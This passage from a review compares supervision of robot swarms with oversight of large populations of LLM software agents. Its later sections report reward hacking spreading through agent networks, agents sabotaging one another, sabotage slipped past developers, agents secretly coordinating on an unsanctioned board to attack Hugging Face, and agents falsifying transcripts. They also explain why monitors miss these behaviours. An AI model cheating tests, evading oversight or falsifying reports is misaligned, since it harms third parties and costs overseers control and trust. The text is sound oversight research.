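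Their design includes beacons that attract or repel robots. A robot may ignore a beacon, each beacon expires after a while, and the supervisor has to wait before placing another. A distracted supervisor therefore can't leave the swarm stuck in one place.

Some swarms need help. Crandall and colleagues simulated 100 unsupervised robots choosing a new base on ten maps. On the easiest map, 99.5 per cent of the robots committed to the best site, but only 3.3 per cent did on the hardest, where traps and obstacles stood between their current base and the best site. A supervisor needs a display that helps distinguish these situations.

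Crandall and colleagues proposed a radial display for swarms whose robots can report only at their base. It draws a shape around the base that bulges in the directions most robots have taken. The computer also estimates when each robot should return. If many robots that went the same way are overdue, the display can warn of danger in that direction. In the flood search, this could reveal a hazard to the north even if no drone survived to report it.

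The radial display would also accept commands. The supervisor could drag part of the shape outward to send more robots in that direction, or inward to send fewer, and the effect would wear off after a time. Crandall and colleagues presented this as a preliminary design and had not yet tested it with users.

A later version showed how many robots were leaving and entering the base in each direction, together with the sites they had reported. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019), used it to compare two strengths of beacon:

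- **Weak beacon:** Exploring robots that came within range had an 80 per cent chance of being drawn in.
- **Strong beacon:** The same happened to exploring robots, but some robots waiting at the base also flew toward the beacon and ignored any site outside its range.

The weak beacon matters mainly at the start, because few robots are still exploring once recruitment is under way. The strong beacon keeps some influence until the swarm chooses.

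Ashcraft and colleagues then simulated a stubborn supervisor who kept placing beacons on one site because of outside information that could be wrong. Strong beacons let this supervisor make the swarm choose any site, however bad, while with weak ones the swarm more often chose the best site anyway. In another simulation, traps unknown to the supervisor surrounded the best site. The swarm lost at least 80 per cent of its robots with strong beacons and at most 21 per cent with weak ones.

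Weak influence therefore protects a swarm from a supervisor's mistakes, but it must also limit the supervisor's good corrections. If 50 drones favour the roof with the power line across it, a supervisor with only weak influence may not be able to stop the other ten from joining them. The swarm does not always choose well by itself, either. When Ashcraft and colleagues placed poorer sites in front of the better ones, unsupervised robots chose the best site in 55 per cent of runs instead of 95 per cent.

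Ideally, then, a supervisor's influence would grow or shrink according to how useful their commands were. Ashcraft (2019), in *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction*, built software to do this, but it worked only with simulated human input and failed with real people. Results from simulated supervisors, including the stubborn one, are therefore an unreliable guide to what people will do.

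With variable influence, the display would also need to show that a command has arrived and how many drones are following it. Otherwise, a supervisor who places a beacon and sees most of the drones ignore it might conclude that the radio has failed.

### When the number of robots changes

Workload can change even when performance does not. In the vanishing-drone experiment, the effort of watching a larger swarm seemed to linger after the swarm shrank slightly. Hunt and colleagues also found the reverse when the swarm grew by two or four drones, with people rating their workload the same as or lower than usual for a swarm of the new size.

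Larger changes eliminated both effects, perhaps because people had to start over. Some participants said sudden increases were stressful or even caused panic. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots in small steps, and using a larger change when a supervisor needs to recover from the effort of watching a bigger swarm.

This advice is tentative. The results come from groups of 16 and 18 people, and Hunt and colleagues report averages and standard errors without significance tests. The participants also only watched the drones. The researchers acknowledge that a real supervisor would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

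The display can cause a similar jump even when no drone joins or leaves. If it replaces an outline with 200 separate drones when the swarm splits, the supervisor suddenly has far more to look at just when a decision is urgent. That may be another reason to show only the drones beside the gap at first, although Hunt and colleagues' task did not involve switching displays.

Too little work may also harm a supervisor's engagement or vigilance, according to Hunt and colleagues, who cite a 2023 *Field Robotics* article by Adams, Hamell and Walker on whether one person can supervise 100 robots of different kinds. A display that handled everything until an emergency could leave its supervisor unprepared to take over.

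### Sharing a swarm with another supervisor

A second supervisor can share the work, but each must then follow the other's intentions as well as the robots' behaviour. Two supervisors who favour different roofs could cancel out each other's commands, and each might blame the drones. Patel's (2020) dissertation, *Improving Human Performance in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, lists unequal workloads, unequal awareness and conflicting commands among the difficulties. It covers eight user studies with 122 participants in total.

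Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, tested what two people supervising the same robots should see. Eighteen students worked in pairs, and each pair had eight minutes to move six objects across a room using nine real robots. Each person held a tablet that added graphics to its camera's view. If both people gave orders to the same robot, it obeyed the later order.

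Every pair tried four versions of the display:

- **No information:** People could give commands but received no feedback on the screen.
- **Labels:** The tablet showed each robot's task and direction next to the robot, along with the partner's commands.
- **Panels:** Icons at the edges of the screen showed which robots and objects were in use and which robots had errors. A log listed the partner's last three commands. People could also mark an object as theirs.
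- **Both:** The tablet showed the labels and the panels.

| What people rated | Version with the best ratings |
|---|---|
| Understanding the partner's intentions and actions | Both |
| Following the progress of the task | Both |
| Understanding what the robots were doing | Labels |
| Clarity of the information | Labels |
| Overall trust | Panels |
| Effort | Both (least effort) |
| Frustration | Panels (least frustration) |

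Ratings on all of these measures differed significantly between versions, but the number of points people scored did not. People improved over their four games, which may have hidden an effect of the display. The pairs were also in the same room as the robots, so they could see a good deal even in the version with no information.

Patel and colleagues call the version with everything the best overall, and most of the ratings support this. But people found the robots easiest to understand with the labels alone. The panels seem to have been more useful for keeping track of a partner. A designer could therefore show each supervisor the robots by default and add the partner's activity when the two supervisors' commands might conflict, such as when both try to influence the same group.

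Patel and colleagues also conclude that labels are better than panels, but part of their evidence is that ten participants preferred labels and eight preferred panels. With 18 participants and 27 measures, one or two of the differences could easily be due to chance. The improvement in understanding a partner's intentions is more convincing, with a p value below .001.

### Was the intervention needed?

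Most of these experiments used simulated robots, small groups or both, and the participants were often students or people recruited online who had never supervised a swarm. Larger trials with trained supervisors would help, but researchers would also have to record whether each intervention was needed. Without that record, they couldn't tell whether supervisors who intervene often do better than those who rarely intervene.

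Few studies have tested whether supervisors who see more intervene better. The 2020 experiment counted how often people were right to reject something. Kolling and colleagues compared whole missions with and without a supervisor. That comparison shows whether people helped overall, but not which of their commands helped.

In a simulation, researchers could test each command separately by returning to the moment just before it and running the rest of the mission many times with the command and many times without it. Suppose the drones choose the right roof in 70 of 100 runs without the command and in 85 of 100 with it. The command then raised the chance of success by about 15 percentage points, give or take 11. If it had lowered the chance, the supervisor should have waited.

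Researchers could also look for missed opportunities by picking moments when the supervisor did nothing and adding a command that was available at the time. They could then tell whether a new display led to fewer harmful commands, fewer missed opportunities, or only more commands.

The replays would have to include the supervisor's later commands, which might change once the swarm took a different course. A program could stand in for the supervisor, but what works with simulated input can fail with people, as Ashcraft's software did. Researchers could make such changes in the commands less likely by replaying only the next minute or so, which would leave the supervisor little time to react.

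## What carries over to supervising large populations of AI software agents?

Many people now supervise software agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Some of these agents work in populations of hundreds or thousands, too many for anyone to follow individually. The findings about robot swarms could help people supervise such populations, but each finding depends on an assumption about the group that does not hold for many software agents.

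### How people supervise software agents now

The usual display is a list. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a screen with one row for each session of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Sessions that need the user's attention appear near the top, and colours mark sessions that are waiting, finished or failed. A small language model writes a one-line summary for each row. The user can open a panel showing a session's latest output or question, or open the full conversation. Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) introduced the screen as a research preview. According to Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code*, people had previously juggled terminal tabs and "an overloaded mental ledger" of what to tackle next.

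OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* presents a similar tool, which runs agents in separate threads organised by project. TechInformed reports that each thread shows the agent's changes to the code so the user can review and comment on them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that dashboards for long-running agents show which ones are running, idle or failed, along with costs, queues and error rates.

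Lists like these don't show how the agents affect one another. A Claude Code session can start further agents, but they don't get their own rows. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a display that covers some of this. Its software divides the user's request into goals, shows progress toward each, and flags conflicts between the agents working on them.

People may approve an agent's plan, a command it wants to run or its finished work, but many stop checking each step. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that users approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic's figures, reprinted by CFA UK, show that new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 per cent, though experienced users also interrupted it more often. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask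 a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so the supervisor's attention depends heavily on the agent detecting that it needs help.

Software can also check actions in place of a person. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that Anthropic's version would still have let the action through in 11 per cent of cases.

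### What studies of users have found

The people in these studies supervise only a few agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding sessions in parallel. Eight said they usually ran three. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight sessions at once, although one also described handing small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions. Developers often failed to notice that an agent had stopped with a question or an error.

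Long and colleagues then built a tool with a planning screen, a log of each session and a dashboard. Sixteen developers had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs with the tool, and 20 minutes for another six without it:

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of 6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 6.1 |
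| Knew what each agent was working on (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The last two differences were not significant, and the difference in knowing what each agent was working on narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests. The tool therefore gave people a much better view of the whole than of each agent, and they did not feel better able to change what an agent did. The results do not show which part of the tool helped. Participants did not have to review the code, so some of the extra jobs may have contained mistakes.

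Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one company. The developers began overseeing an agent before it did any work, by setting limits and planning the job with it. They found the agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, which is a mistake if the agent has cheated on the tests.

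Warnings do not always help. In an experiment that Long and colleagues cite, 94 per cent of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had added. Even when a monitor warned people, 56 per cent accepted the harmful code.

### Summarising more transcripts than anyone can read

Software agents leave transcripts, written records of their reasoning and actions. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* notes that one transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. At 200,000 tokens each, the transcripts of 1,200 agents would total 240 million tokens. Long and colleagues put adult reading speed at about 5.3 tokens a second, so one person would need about 12,600 hours, or six years of full-time work, to read them all.

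Transluce's tool Docent uses a language model to read agent transcripts. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the model can check each transcript separately for a behaviour, such as trying to open files that do not exist, and then group the results by cause. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) advises checking a sample of such results against human judgement. In one of its own analyses, UK AISI found that two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required them to use one every turn. A simple measure across transcripts revealed this fault, which someone reading a single transcript might have dismissed as a slip.

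These tools group transcripts by how similar they are, not by which agents influenced each other. If two agents make the same mistake independently and two more copy it from another agent, all four may end up in the same group.

*Within the MDT Room* (2026) describes DiLLS, a tool that summarises agents' behaviour at three levels of detail. DiLLS significantly improved developers' ability to find and understand failures, but the agents were centrally controlled, and finding a failure is a different task from deciding whether to intervene. According to *AgentGUI* (2026), existing tools rarely combine observing agents with steering them.

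### What each swarm lesson assumes

| Lesson from swarms | Premise | Tested with people supervising software agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Put a summary beside the individual detail | The summary includes the measures that would reveal trouble | Partly, with about three agents |
| Use group measures that reveal splits | Agents affect one another, and a computer can record how | No |
| Show agreement as it grows | Agents choose among the same options and win one another over gradually | No |
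| Mark outliers | Most agents are working properly, and their errors are independent | Only for agents that had stopped or needed an answer |
| Let the group settle before intervening | The group improves if left alone, and waiting does no lasting harm | No |

A list that summarizes each agent in its own row can easily fail to reveal trouble. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents sharing a system with limited capacity. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests to run jobs, and the system accepted 117. Every row would have shown a busy agent, but a count of accepted jobs would have revealed the problem at once.

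One group measure may not be enough to show how well agents coordinate. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a game together, the agents with some newer models merged most of their work into the shared program, but most of them did so while hardly touching one another's files. A high share of merged work can therefore look like good coordination even when agents work mostly apart. A display would need to show both the share of work merged and how much code the agents shared.

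### How an average can hide a cluster of cheating

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Honest agents accepted the failure or reported the test, while cheating agents broke the rules by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

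Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others were always honest. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

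Suppose that only a tenth of the agents had a cheating neighbour. The overall rate would be:

0.1 × 44% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.4% + 1.8% = 6.2%

In a network of 256 agents, about 26 would have a cheating neighbour, and 11 of those would cheat, compared with about five of the other 230. A dial that showed only the overall cheating rate, 6 per cent, would not show that most of the cheating was in one small part of the network.

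The same 6 per cent can also lead to different amounts of cheating later, depending on where the cheaters are. Suppose 16 agents cheat on the grid from Vaid's comparison of network shapes. If they form a compact patch, about 33 agents will have a cheating neighbour. If they are scattered at random, about 80 will. At the rates that Vaid found, about 19 agents would cheat in the next round if the cheaters were in a patch, and about 40 if they were scattered. This estimate ignores the extra influence of having several cheating neighbours, which would raise the figure for the patch. A display should therefore count the agents that have a cheating neighbour as well as those that have cheated.

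Vaid did not randomly choose which agents would have a cheating neighbour in each round, so the 44 per cent figure may partly reflect other differences between agents. But exposure also raised cheating in smaller experiments that controlled what agents saw. The spread is not inevitable, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. All the networks used one OpenAI model, and in a separate test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

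### When agreement spreads too fast or for the wrong reason

In the flood search, support for a roof builds up as drones recruit one another, so a bar can show it approaching the quorum. By contrast, a single example swayed many of Vaid's agents. When a shared record contained one cheat that an automatic check had accepted, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44 to 96 per cent with one model, and from 17 to 58 per cent with another. If all the agents in a team read the same record, a bar showing support could stay near zero and then almost fill in a single round. Showing the supervisor how many agents are about to read the record would give more warning.

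Agreement among agents may also be a poor sign that their choice is good. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups using the model Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

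A drone that favours a roof flies back to inspect it, so the number of drones favouring a roof is some evidence of its quality. But software agents may agree only because they have read one another's messages, so a useful display might show how many agents have checked the evidence themselves and list facts that only one agent has mentioned.

### When the outlier is right

Marking unusual agents works if most agents are behaving properly. In Vaid's teams, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat. A detector that treated the majority as normal would flag the honest agents.

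Agents built on the same model can make the same mistake without copying one another. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, 18 of them chose exactly the same name for a branch of the program. A shared camera fault could similarly mislead a majority of drones, but agents built on one model share far more than a single component. Using more of them to judge other agents may therefore add little independent evidence.

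A fixed standard is safer than a comparison with the majority. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. In Vaid's experiment, a reviewing agent that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Still, 59 of the 172 agents that later saw a cheat in the record also cheated. So besides finding the faulty agent, the supervisor may need to know which agents have read its work.

### When waiting makes things worse

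Neglect benevolence applies only to groups that improve when left alone, but Vaid's networks got worse. Early warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without the warnings.

Warnings also worked less well once the automatic check had accepted a cheat. In small teams, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. A supervisor who waits to be sure that a pattern is real might therefore have to correct a record that the agents already trust.

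Other groups do settle. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. The agents sabotaged one another at first. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A supervisor would therefore need to know which model the agents used before deciding to wait. Even the groups that reached a truce did damage first.

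*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that act at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions. A robot swarm that takes a minute to agree on a heading usually loses only time, whereas a software agent can delete a database in that minute.

### What a group display would have shown at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

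A list would have shown thousands of agents working on their assigned tasks. An average would also have hidden much of the activity. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, for example, those on the board would have been only 6 per cent of the total.

A count of linked groups would have been more revealing. A swarm's supervisor worries when a group that should stay together splits in two, but this supervisor should have worried as soon as any two agents were linked, because each should have been alone. More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of its first message on the evening of 8 July, and the attack began on 11 July. A display of the largest linked group could have given the supervisor about two days to act.

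That display would have had to record a channel that was not supposed to exist. If it had drawn only the links the designers had planned, it would have shown no links. Even METR's data, which investigators assembled afterwards, missed a small part of the communication.

METR also sorted the messages by subject and plotted the number sent each hour. Many of the early messages were questions and requests. By 10 July, most concerned ways to trick the automatic scorer, and the next day about 60 per cent of the board's messages and files related to the attack. A live version of this graph would have resembled the display of growing support in a colony. But a language model would have had to sort the messages, and METR's classifier did not reliably separate some categories.

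A leader display might also have worked better than it does for robots. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total during its active periods, and nine agents in a sample of 30 had received work that traced back to it. A supervisor who saw only the agents giving the most orders would have learned a lot about what the population was trying to do.

A detector that learned what was normal from earlier training runs might have treated the agents' unsanctioned message boards as ordinary. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary under the same title that, according to OpenAI, agents had used such boards in training since May.

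### How the differences change the lessons

| How software agents differ from swarm robots | Lessons this weakens | Lessons this strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| They do not follow a few simple rules | Forecasting the group by simulating its rules | Testing forecasts separately for each model |
| They can hold explicit plans | Inferring intent from movement | Showing goals, reasons and projected outcomes, as in the SAT model |
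| They leave written records | Using a summary because the link cannot carry the detail | Opening the detail on demand and tracing how a behaviour spread |
| They have no natural position on a map | Outlines, centres and recognising patterns by eye | Drawing links, such as who reads whose work |
| They may work on unrelated tasks | Averages, counts of agreement and comparison with the majority | Ranking agents by how urgently they need attention |
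| They may report falsely | Summaries based on what agents report about themselves | Comparing independent records and checking against a fixed standard |

Explicit plans make the SAT model easier to apply to a single agent, but the plans of individual agents do not form a plan for the group. Each of Anthropic's three conflicting agents had a clear goal, and displaying those goals would have helped by showing that they were incompatible.

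Software agents have no physical positions to map, so the designer has to choose what "near" means. Two agents might count as close because they edit the same file, read the same record or have the same task. If a cheat spread through a shared record, the agents using the cheat would form an obvious cluster on a diagram of which agents read which records, but might look scattered on a diagram of tasks.

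Some tools also let developers use written records to return to an earlier point in an agent's work, change something and run it again, which is difficult with real robots. This could show whether an agent would have cheated if it hadn't seen its neighbour's code, although developers would need many reruns because the agent might act differently each time.

For displays based on summaries, the most serious difference from robot swarms is that software agents may falsify their reports. In Anthropic's agent view, the row for a working session shows what the session reports it is doing. A robot with a broken sensor also sends wrong data, but its errors do not depend on who will read them. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some false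 entries. All the falsifications it saw were small in scale, and Greenblatt adds that they were easy to notice and that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Even so, a supervisor would be safer checking the agents' accounts against records they cannot change, such as network traffic.

METR also had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A summary of a large population can therefore be wrong even if every transcript is accurate.

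### The case against the comparison

Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) asked in *LLM-Powered Swarms* whether groups of language-model agents meet the usual standards for a swarm: decentralisation, simplicity, emergence and scalability. They reproduced flocking and an ant-inspired search method with such agents. The flocking simulation took about 300 times as much computing time as the ordinary version. Computing costs have changed since, but a language model is still far more complex than a robot that follows a three-line rule.

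Most agents that people supervise today are also not meant to behave like a swarm. Eleven of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed divided up their work so that the agents would not interfere with one another. The fan-out formula, which covers independent robots, suits these agents better than any finding about flocks. Two other approaches to oversight do not depend on robots at all. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) starts from Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, an older account of how people oversee automated systems. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight at scale as directing limited human attention, with rules for when an agent must ask for help.

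Even the agents at OpenAI were partly an organisation, with a coordinator that planned and assigned work. People who trace infections already map contacts, so we don't need swarm research to see that an average can hide a cluster.

Robot swarms are most comparable to populations of software agents that read and build on one another's work without a central controller, as in Vaid's networks. The patterns in those networks came from local influence and weren't described in any agent's instructions. But the swarm experiments measured how well people judged moving dots, outlines and support for sites. We can't predict from those scores how well a supervisor would read a diagram of 256 agents and the links between them, and nobody seems to have tested that with a human supervisor.
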